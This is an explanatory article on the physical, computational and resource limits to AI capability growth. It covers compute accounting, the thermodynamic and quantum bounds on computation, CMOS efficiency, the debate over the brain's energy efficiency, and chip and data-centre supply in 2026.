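# Physical and computational limits on the growth of AI capabilities and their effects

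## What does it mean to say that AI has limits?

Limits on artificial intelligence (AI) are the bounds that physics, mathematics and the supply of resources place on how capable AI systems can become, how quickly they can improve and how much they can change the world. Some of these bounds follow from natural law, such as the rule that no signal can travel faster than light. Others come from the supply of chips, electricity and training data, and they change from year to year as companies invest and engineers find better methods. People use the word "limit" for both kinds, although the first is permanent and a chip shortage may end within a year.

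As a comparison, suppose a bottle factory has four electric furnaces that can each make 25,000 bottles a day, a power line that could feed six such furnaces, and customers who would take 180,000 bottles a day. The factory makes 100,000 bottles a day. To make more, it needs another furnace, because more customers or a thicker power line would not increase its output.

### Counting the work

Most of the work a computer does for AI is arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, which engineers call floating-point numbers. Adding or multiplying two of these numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. For example, working out 1.5 × 2.25 takes one FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training Grok 4, a large AI system that the company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This was the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of at the time.

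FLOP measures an amount of work, FLOP/s the rate of doing it, and FLOP/J the number of operations per joule of energy. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. An H100 manages roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the site could in principle repeat the whole Grok 4 run in about four days. (Real runs reach only part of the chips' rated speed, so a week or two is more realistic.)

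Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computation behind leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold (four orders of magnitude) since 2020 and is now growing 5× a year (0.7 orders of magnitude).

The Grok 4 figure covers only training, the computation that produces a model. Using the model afterwards is called inference. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes about two FLOP per token (a word or piece of a word) for each of the model's parameters (its learned numbers). A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a thousand-token answer, and the computation used to train Grok 4 would be enough for 2.5 trillion such answers.

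Raw FLOP counts don't include improvements in software, so researchers also use a measure called effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method reaches an old result with a third of the arithmetic, a training run that uses the method and 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For example, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b does far better than GPT-3, from 2020, on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, although both took the same amount of compute to train.

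*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that better algorithms alone doubled effective compute in image recognition about every nine months. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found a doubling time of eight months, with a range of 5 to 14, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate the overall growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

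The software factor is by far the least certain of the three. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. The conversion from raw to effective compute therefore depends on the size of the run and on which old method is the baseline. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress is 10× a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. Compounded over five years, the two ends differ by a factor of about ten million. Physical law limits the raw FLOP per joule, but the capability gained per FLOP is a separate question with far worse data.

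### From inputs to effects

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three inputs to progress in frontier AI: compute, algorithmic advances and data. Compute requires chips and energy. The inputs produce capabilities, meaning the tasks a system can do, and capabilities have effects once people use them. A limit on one of these stages does not necessarily limit the next.

The length of training runs, for example, has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. It also found that runs longer than about nine months are not worth doing for economic reasons. The leading developers should reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs have supplied roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so reaching the limit would slow that growth unless developers responded by training on more chips at once. Even if compute stopped growing, better algorithms or data could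 still raise capability.

Plentiful inputs can also fail to produce capability. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that standard growth models treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. They imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli reasonably finds this implausible. More inference compute runs more copies of a model, but if a task is beyond the model, the extra copies may fail at it too.

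AI capabilities also do not translate directly into effects. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do every job. The tasks come mostly from software, the human times are those of people new to the project, and most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score.

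AI's effects can also keep spreading after its capabilities stall, because existing models can become cheap enough to use much more widely. Genewein and colleagues suppose that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls 4× a year, which they consider conservative. Work that takes a billion dollars of computing today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This calculation doesn't require smarter models, but it does require the price trend to last a decade. Lower prices also help less where only the best model will do, as in defending a network against attackers who have also upgraded.

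### Hard limits, bottlenecks and the binding constraint

A hard limit follows from physical law or mathematical proof. Melting a kilogram of glass, for example, takes a minimum amount of heat that no furnace design can reduce. A bottleneck is a constraint that money, invention or time can loosen, such as the capacity of a glass factory's power line. In computing, the Landauer limit (the least heat that erasing one bit of information must release) is a hard limit, while the supply of chips is a bottleneck. Even a hard limit applies only where its premises hold, so anyone who invokes one has to check them. The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing would not be subject to it.

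Limits on how capable AI can become are also easy to confuse with limits on how fast it can improve. If the factory's site has room for only ten furnaces, that limits its size, whereas the year builders need to install each furnace limits how fast it grows. Installing them faster would not make room for an eleventh. Epoch AI reports that a data centre drawing a gigawatt takes about two years to build. This slows the growth of computing power but does not cap it. Similarly, no known law would stop machines at human level, but that is not evidence that they will pass it soon.

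At any moment one constraint usually sets the actual result, and economists call it the binding constraint. For the factory it is whichever of furnaces, power and orders allows the fewest bottles:

| Stage | Furnaces allow | Power line allows | Customers order | Bottles per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 150,000 | 180,000 | 100,000 |
| After buying four more furnaces | 200,000 | 150,000 | 180,000 | 150,000 |
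| After doubling the power line | 200,000 | 300,000 | 180,000 | 180,000 |

The minimum heat for melting glass appears nowhere in the table. It holds at every stage and makes no difference at any of them, because something else always runs out sooner. Doubling the furnaces raised output by only half, since the power line took over as the constraint partway. (Taking the smallest number assumes that inputs cannot stand in for one another. Often they partly can, as insulation does for electricity.)

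AI companies may be approaching such a handover. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes how growing revenue and investment have let OpenAI and Anthropic add computing power faster than the world as a whole. They can do this while others hold most AI chips. Once the leading companies hold a large share of those chips, their growth depends on the world's chip output, and speeding that up is a much bigger undertaking when spending on it already approaches a trillion dollars a year.

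Tadepalli gives a mathematical version, in a model of AI systems doing AI research. Progress in the model depends on capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of compute yields. Each has a rate of return, and whether progress speeds up or slows down in the long run depends only on the lower one. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so raising the capability return to 10 would not change the long-run result. It is uncertain which of the two limits progress, because efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations and capability had the lower return in the rest.

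### Six limits on a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues ask what would still constrain an artificial superintelligence if all the bottlenecks were removed. By their standard, such a system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They conclude that even this system would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they list six kinds of fundamental limit.

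| Kind of limit | What it restricts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of signals, the energy and speed of computation, the information that fits in a finite space | Speed of light, Landauer limit, Bremermann's limit, Bekenstein bound |
| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace with enough precision | Living organisms, economies, weather |
| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter can exist, and how fast anyone can build them | Construction takes time, energy and materials |
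| Ignorance | Prediction and control, given incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement | Finite precision of every instrument |
| Complexity theory | Problems whose cost in computation grows too fast with their size | P versus NP |
| Logic | Questions that no procedure can settle | Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the halting problem |

Some rows describe firmer limits than others. Gödel's theorems are proved and will not change. The real-time limit will loosen as simulation improves, at least for some experiments. Bounds from complexity theory often concern the worst case, and approximate answers frequently take far less computation.

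The list comes with a caution that it is hard to use for deciding whether a superintelligence could do some particular thing, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the climate of 1750. This is partly because the physical limits are given in joules, bits and seconds, so someone first has to work out how much energy, computation or time the feat requires. That depends on the method, which nobody has yet. In the factory, the minimum heat per kilogram gives the least energy needed to make a million bottles, but it doesn't help in deciding whether an unbreakable bottle is possible.

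When a claim does include a quantity, we can rule out any scheme that needs more energy than the bound allows, but a scheme that needs less may still fail for many other reasons.

Genewein and colleagues also describe a ceiling on intelligence. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns and plans. No other agent can expect to do better on average across all computable tasks, when simpler tasks are weighted more heavily. Computers can't run AIXI exactly and can only approximate it from below, so although the ceiling exists, it is little help in estimating how far beneath it a practical machine would have to stop.

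### Why growth curves bend

Some forecasts of AI progress have no ceiling. The simplest growth model is exponential, dN/dt = N/T, where N is the quantity and T is a constant. Growth is proportional to size, so the doubling time never changes, and N becomes very large but is finite on every date. In hyperbolic growth, dN/dt = N²/C, where C is another constant, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, its progress could, on some assumptions, follow an equation of this sort.

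World population followed a hyperbola for three centuries. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the available figures and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They chose the exact day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, checked the curve against modern data and found a good fit from 1700 to 2000, with the date of infinity moving only to 2030. After 2000, the actual population fell below the curve.

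They had to leave it at some point, since people need food and space, and the same goes for anything that consumes a finite resource. The standard way to write this is the logistic equation, dN/dt = (N/T)(1 − N/K), where K is the ceiling. Its solution is an S-shaped curve that climbs, is steepest at half of K and then levels off. (Levelling off is the gentle case. Yakovenko expects population to peak and decline.)

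K is hard to estimate from the early part of the curve because it has little effect there. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is 99% of the exponential rate, and at 10% it is still 90%. Ordinary noise in the data hides a difference that small. METR does not fit S-curves to its time horizons partly because, with only the left side of the curve, slight changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

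Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models up to November 2025. They estimated that the curve bent on 6 June 2025, but did not claim to have refuted exponential growth, and said that data alone could not decide the matter. A curve of this type tops out at twice its height at the bend. GPT-5, released two months after the estimated bend, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fit implied a ceiling somewhere under five hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which is otherwise critical of METR's methods, reported that METR's series still showed exponential growth up to Claude Mythos in May 2026. By then METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

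The failed fit is not evidence that the bend is far off. Ge and colleagues also show that the product of several S-curves, each representing a new technique that arrives as the last one levels off, can look like one long exponential until the techniques run out. In that case, it would be hard to predict the slowdown from the past curve.

An independent estimate of the ceiling is more useful, and it does not have to be precise. Suppose a physical bound on training compute is twelve orders of magnitude above the present level. At the present growth rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, training compute would reach it in about 17 years. An error of a factor of a thousand in the bound would change that date by only about four years, while halving the growth rate would delay it by about 17.

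## How much computation do the laws of physics allow?

The gap of twelve orders of magnitude in that example was hypothetical, but physics does limit computing. The highest limits apply to any machine. A much lower one applies only to machines that erase information, and a still lower one applies to the kind of chip that runs today's AI.

### Energy, speed and memory

Bremermann's limit, c²/h, caps computation at about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of computer. The mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann used E = mc² to calculate the energy in a kilogram of matter, 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and divided it by Planck's constant h, which links energy to frequency in quantum mechanics. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd noted that critics had said Bremermann misinterpreted the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

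A later theorem gives nearly the same number with a stronger justification. To compute, a machine has to change from one physical state to another that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the first. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that an isolated system needs a time of at least h/(4E) to make such a change, where E is its average energy above its lowest possible energy.

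The proof uses the overlap between a quantum state and the same state a time t later. For a mixture of energy levels Eₙ with weights pₙ, this overlap is S(t) = Σ pₙ exp(−2πiEₙt/h), and the two states are fully distinct when S(t) = 0. For any x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this inequality to every term gives Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S, where E is the average energy. When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h and therefore t ≥ h/4E.

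An older bound has the same form, but uses the spread of the energy, ΔE, in place of the average, E. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, proved that a system can reach the combined limit exactly only when E and ΔE are equal, as they are for a system that flips back and forth between two states. A system that moves through a long sequence of different states can go at most half as fast. At this slower rate, each joule of energy that a computer contains adds at most 3 × 10³³ operations per second to its top speed, and the computer does not have to use up that energy.

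Lloyd applied the theorem to a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop" that uses all of its mass as energy for computing. It could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Splitting the work among more processors would not raise this total, because each would get less energy and run proportionally slower.

Colossus 2 performs about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Even if one FLOP took a thousand of Lloyd's elementary operations, the laptop could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 10⁻²¹ seconds.

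Nobody can build the laptop, however. To use all its energy, it would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 600 million degrees, a state that Lloyd likens to a thermonuclear explosion. Its error rate could not exceed one in ten billion operations, and clearing even those errors would release 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. In a real computer, almost all the energy stays in the mass of the particles and isn't used for computing, and each bit is held by a great many electrons. Lloyd estimates that ordinary solid matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram. One kilogram would still be 19 orders of magnitude faster than the whole of Colossus 2. Small quantum computers already flip single bits as fast as the theorem allows for the tiny energies involved, but the theorem will not constrain AI in any foreseeable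 future.

Physics also limits how much information a system can store. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is h/2π. If it could hold more, someone could lower it into a black hole and reduce the total entropy of the universe, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many microscopic states a system could be in. For one kilogram within a radius of five centimetres, the Bekenstein bound is 1.3 × 10⁴² bits. By comparison, a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Lloyd's laptop would hold only about 2 × 10³¹ bits, because hot radiation stores far less than the bound allows. A black hole reaches the bound, but a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it holds just 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

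### The speed of light

Today's chips are much closer to the limit on signal speed. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) points out that light in a vacuum travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100. Signals in wires travel at roughly half that speed.

| Machine | Width | One-way delay at the speed of light | H100 clock cycles |
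|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 2.9 cm | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.17 |
| Data centre | 1 km | 3.3 microseconds | 6,100 |
| Earth-sized computer | 12,700 km | 42 milliseconds | 78 million |

This delay is called latency, and cables that carry more data do not shorten it. Its effect depends on how often the parts of a machine need to communicate. A thousand chips that each search a different part of a library can work for minutes without contact. Training clusters exchange results constantly, so latency slows them much more. It has the greatest effect on a single chain of reasoning in which each step needs results from every part of the machine.

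The faster a machine runs, the less distance its signals can cover between one step and the next. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the brain as a computing device, puts the fastest nerve signals at 100 metres per second and the fastest firing rate of neurons at about 1,000 times a second. A nerve signal can therefore travel 10 centimetres, most of the width of a brain, between one firing and the next. In the same time, a signal moving at the speed of light travels 300 kilometres. If signals are to cross a machine between steps, a machine that runs a thousand times faster than the brain can be at most 300 metres wide, and one that runs a million times faster can be at most 30 centimetres wide.

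An Earth-sized computer with the same proportion would take steps of 42 milliseconds, about 40 times as long as the brain's. It could not be a single fast mind, but it could contain enormous numbers of fast minds that exchange messages much as people in different cities do. A design whose distant parts communicate less often than the brain's could be wider without being slower. Better hardware worsens the mismatch between the speed of computation and the speed of communication. In Lloyd's laptop, each bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine's ten-centimetre width.

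### The Landauer limit

For machines that erase information, the ceiling comes from heat. Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. It has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Erasing the cell sets it to 0, whatever it held before. One possible state remains, and the entropy of the cell is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics the total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q adds entropy Q/T to surroundings at temperature T, which gives the Landauer limit:

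Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Ordinary logic operations often erase information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. It outputs 0 for the other three combinations, so a 0 isn't enough to determine what the inputs were. A NOT gate loses no information, because its input can be determined from its output. John von Neumann, a pioneer of computer design, guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy. As Lloyd recounts, Rolf Landauer corrected this by showing that only operations that lose information must do so.

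A computer could put off this use of energy by never erasing anything, but it would soon run out of memory. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and keeps ten unwanted bits from each operation fills 1,250 terabytes every second. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) states explicitly that the limit holds for machines that reuse their memory and return it to a standard state. Blank memory can stand in for energy for a while, but blanking it beforehand takes energy.

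Cooling the chip does not avoid the limit either. At 30 K, erasing a bit releases a tenth as much heat as at 300 K. But Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic bounds on energy use in Deep Neural Networks*, shows that even a perfect refrigerator uses the other nine tenths of the energy to pump that heat out to the warm room. The T in the limit is therefore the temperature of the place where the heat ends up.

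To compare the limit with AI chips, someone has to decide how many bits a FLOP erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, starts from 8-bit numbers. An operation takes in two of them and puts out one, so it loses eight bits, and the note allows about two more for intermediate results. Ten erasures per operation give a maximum of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. Chips in March 2025 managed about 10¹³, which left 6.5 orders of magnitude. (The note uses this as one term in a larger estimate that also covers software and chip production.)

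The figure of ten is a guess. A real multiplier is a network of gates, many of which discard information along the way. The table shows how much the guess matters.

| Bits erased per operation | Maximum FLOP/J at 300 K | Room above 10¹³ FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 7.5 orders of magnitude |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 |

A tenfold error in this guess moves the result by one order of magnitude, so chips would still be far from the limit even if the guess were very bad. Engineers often allow about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) for a bit that switches quickly and reliably, which is 56 times the minimum and would lower the result by another 1.7 orders of magnitude.

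The baseline has also moved since March 2025, though probably not by much. The energy efficiency of graphics chips has historically doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, efficiency rose by about 0.2 orders of magnitude by the end of 2026, and closing the gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude would take nearly 60 years.

### Where ordinary chips lose energy

Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor). A CMOS chip represents a bit as electric charge on transistors and wires. When the bit changes, the chip drains the charge and loses almost all its energy as heat, far more than the Landauer limit requires. Ho and colleagues collected typical costs in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules):

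| Action | Energy in femtojoules |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit FLOP | about 150 |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 600 |
| Reading one bit from external memory | about 5,000 |
| Landauer limit for one bit, for comparison | 0.000003 |

Moving data takes more energy than doing arithmetic on it. Reading one 16-bit number from external memory takes about 80,000 femtojoules, more than 500 times as much as using it in one operation, so designers try to have chips use each number many times each time it is fetched. Shrinking transistors has made this imbalance worse, because a smaller transistor needs less energy to switch but a given length of wire needs about as much charge as before, and chips now contain kilometres of wire.

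To estimate how far CMOS could improve, Ho and colleagues split the energy of a FLOP into two parts:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first part covers transistors and is the heat from each switch, Q, times the number of switches, N. The second covers wires and is the product of capacitance per metre, C, average length, L, the number of wires (the model assumes one for each switch) and the square of the voltage, V. The model omits leakage, the current that seeps through idle transistors, because modern designs have cut it so much.

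They then gave each quantity a range. Q ranges from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about ten times the Landauer limit, to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The number of switches in a 4-bit operation ranges from 30, for a bare multiplier in which a tenth of the transistors are active, to 3,000. Voltage ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. With every quantity at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, transistors and wires each use a little over 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, so a breakthrough in only one of them would at best halve the total.

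Many random combinations gave a central estimate of the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J for 4-bit numbers. Multiplying numbers with four times as many digits takes about 16 times the work, so the 16-bit equivalent is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J. The H100 achieved 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J, which left room for about a 200-fold improvement, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000.

This estimate dates from 2023, and chips have since used up some of the room for improvement. If Forethought's figure of 10¹³ FLOP/J for March 2025 refers to 8-bit operations, the same model leaves room for efficiency to improve by a factor of about 120. Two years of progress are small compared with the range of the original estimate. The model also covers only digital chips that store bits as charge, switch irreversibly and keep memory separate from logic, so a technology that drops one of these features could beat the estimate.

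Ho and colleagues also considered an extreme case in which one year-long training run, on CMOS chips at the estimated limit, uses as much primary energy as the whole world did in 2021, about 5 × 10²⁰ joules. The run would yield about 10³⁵ FLOP, 200 million times the training compute of Grok 4. No one would use the world's whole energy supply on a training run, so the practical maximum for CMOS on Earth is lower, probably by a few orders of magnitude.

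### Computing below the Landauer limit

A computer that erases nothing can in principle go below the limit. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done using only reversible steps, whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. For example, a reversible version of AND keeps both inputs and writes the answer into a third bit. The leftover inputs accumulate, so the machine copies the final answer into blank memory and then runs the calculation backwards to return everything else to its starting state. This roughly doubles the number of steps and temporarily takes extra memory.

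The machine must also recover the energy in its circuits, and that takes time. Charging a capacitor abruptly wastes as much energy as the capacitor stores. If the voltage rises gradually over a time t, the waste is proportional to 1/t, so running half as fast halves the heat per operation, but the same total output then takes twice as many devices. Reversible computing therefore saves electricity by using more hardware, which has not been worth the money for AI. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, by Ho and colleagues' figures, and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. Halving the electricity bill would have saved $1,500 but required a second $30,000 chip.

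Reversible computing, which uses extra hardware to save energy, becomes more worthwhile if hardware gets cheap and energy stays expensive. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who has spent years on reversible computing, expected the best designs to balance the extra hardware against the energy saved, with the balance shifting as reversible devices improve. He also estimated that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing, so the lack of a competitive product is weak evidence that none is possible. Errors are a more basic problem, because correcting an error means erasing it, and each erasure dissipates at least the minimum energy set by Landauer's principle.

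Analog machines offer another way to lower the minimum energy of computation. A neural network alternates between multiplying its inputs by fixed weights and applying a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Tkachenko points out that light scattering through a suitable material can do the multiplications with no minimum energy. In a fast analog machine, the neurons still have to reset after every pass, and each reset takes energy on the scale of kT, but a language model has far fewer neurons than weights. For Llama 65B, a model with 65 billion parameters, the lower bound is about 10⁻¹⁴ joules per token, while actual hardware uses about 4 joules.

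Tkachenko also describes a "quasi-static" network whose minimum energy per answer is zero. It works like a set of connected springs whose resting position is the answer. The input changes so slowly that the springs stay at their resting position as that position shifts. Each input has only one resting position, so the network never stores a bit that it would later have to erase. It reaches zero energy per answer only when it runs infinitely slowly.

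The energy needed for training is harder to avoid. Tkachenko's bound for training a quasi-static network is about 2NDkT, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training examples. With less energy, random thermal motion would drown out what the network learns from the data. A digital computer at the Landauer limit needs about 100NDkT. But many current models use only a small share of their parameters on any one token, and the digital figure counts only that share, so digital training could take less energy. Energy bounds also don't reflect that anyone can copy a trained digital model almost for free, whereas each analog machine may need its own training.

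*Energy-efficiency Limits on Training AI Systems using Learning-in-Memory* (Chen, Leugering and colleagues, 2024) argues that ideal bounds of this kind allow unlimited time, and calculates the energy needed to train at a useful speed. In its scheme, a memory cell keeps its value behind an energy barrier, which is low early in training, when values change often, and rises as they settle. The paper projects 10⁸ to 10⁹ joules for a model with 10¹⁵ parameters and 10²⁸ FLOP of training, six to seven orders of magnitude below the projection for present hardware. At ten erasures per FLOP, the Landauer limit for 10²⁸ FLOP is 3 × 10⁸ joules. The projection therefore assumes memory that wastes almost no energy, which would be hard to achieve in a real device.

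### Is the brain already near the limit?

The human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues that it is within about an order of magnitude of the thermodynamic limit for its size. If that is right, hardware will have little room left to improve once it matches the brain's efficiency, and an AI could then gain little by designing better chips for itself. Cannell later used the argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who had put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the limit.

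A plain Landauer calculation supports Yudkowsky's view. Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses, the junctions between neurons, perform very roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, each comparable to one low-precision multiplication. At ten bit erasures per operation, the minimum power would be 3 to 30 millionths of a watt. The brain uses about a million times as much. Cannell reaches a far higher minimum by adding the energy needed for reliability, wiring and analog arithmetic. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a published reply, disputes all three additions.

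**Reliability.** Heat constantly jostles a bit, and Cannell argues that switching one reliably takes about 1 electronvolt, or 0.1 if the machine can tolerate errors. An energy of kT ln 2, about 0.02 electronvolts, would be enough only if the switch took infinitely long or failed half the time. The reply to Cannell is that a reliable bit does have to contain that much energy, but erasing the bit doesn't have to waste it, because a good enough device could recover all but kT ln 2. Cannell answered that conventional computers and brains do waste it. The reply is right about the physics. Bits can even share the extra energy, beyond kT ln 2 each, that reliability requires. Erasing 100 bits at once with an energy of 50kT + 100kT ln 2 fails about as rarely as erasing one bit with 50kT, and the extra energy falls to half a kT per bit.

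Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that moving a bit across each tile takes as much energy as making a fresh copy. This gives at least 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and 0.1 to 1 watt for all the wiring in the brain. According to the reply, moving a bit is not the same as erasing it, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had already acknowledged optical and superconducting links as exceptions but considered them impractical at small scales.

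The tile model also describes ordinary wires poorly. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which reports on a contest to check Cannell's analysis, includes an objection from the physicist Steven Byrnes. When the voltage at one end of a short wire on a chip rises, the whole wire rises with it, so no energy is spent on a series of copies. Another entrant, spxtr, calculated the losses in 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable. With an input of 1 watt, the cable turns 0.906 watts into heat and can carry up to 160 billion bits per second. It therefore loses 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times less than Cannell's minimum. This refutes the claim that the minimum is a general physical limit, but it doesn't show that chip wiring can improve as much, because the cable is far too thick to use on a chip.

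**Analog arithmetic.** Synapses multiply by letting charged particles through, and random variation in the number of particles makes the result imprecise. Cannell estimates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles, or several thousand electronvolts, per multiplication. The reply argues that machines need not multiply this way, and that a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could in principle use less than 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell responded that this figure ignores the gates and wires that any buildable multiplier would need.

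The CMOS estimate gives some support to Cannell. Converted to 8-bit numbers, the central figure of Ho and colleagues is about 5,300 electronvolts per operation. This is close to Cannell's figure for a synapse, although they derived it in an entirely different way, from transistors and wires. At that energy per operation, the brain's operations would take roughly 0.1 to 1 watt, so the brain is one or two orders of magnitude from the limit for conventional chips. It is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit.

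The two sides were largely arguing about different limits. Cannell came close to saying so in the discussion under the reply, agreeing to say "limits for conventional computation" in future. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical and judged the tile model probably invalid. Physicists interviewed in 2020 by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, also expected the brain to be far from the Landauer limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert cited the elaborate machinery a neuron uses to send a single bit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel pointed out that nerves use far more energy than their simple messages require.

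Cannell's narrower claim still matters for forecasts. If the first AI systems to match people run on conventional chips, those chips may be able to become only about a hundred times more energy-efficient, and further gains would require new kinds of hardware that take years to develop. But an AI does not have to match the brain's efficiency to compete with people. A commenter in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* considered the whole dispute irrelevant for this reason, and imagined a server that performs like a brain but draws 1,000 times the power. Such a server would use 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

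## How fast can computing power grow in the next decade?

The pace of AI in the next few years depends on how many chips factories can make and how quickly companies can pay for, house and power them. Physical limits will not determine that pace, because conventional chips could still become roughly a hundred times more efficient.

### Computing power in late 2026

Grok 4's training run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was still the largest known in September 2026, according to Epoch AI. Larger runs may have gone unreported, because data on closed models has been sparse since early 2025.

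Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported hints of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, appear in Nvidia's accounts.

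The largest data centres can now draw about a gigawatt, more than the city of San Diego's average of about 800 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts in November 2026 and Colossus 2 at 946. About 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 2 has more computing power than New Carlisle because its chips do more computation per watt.

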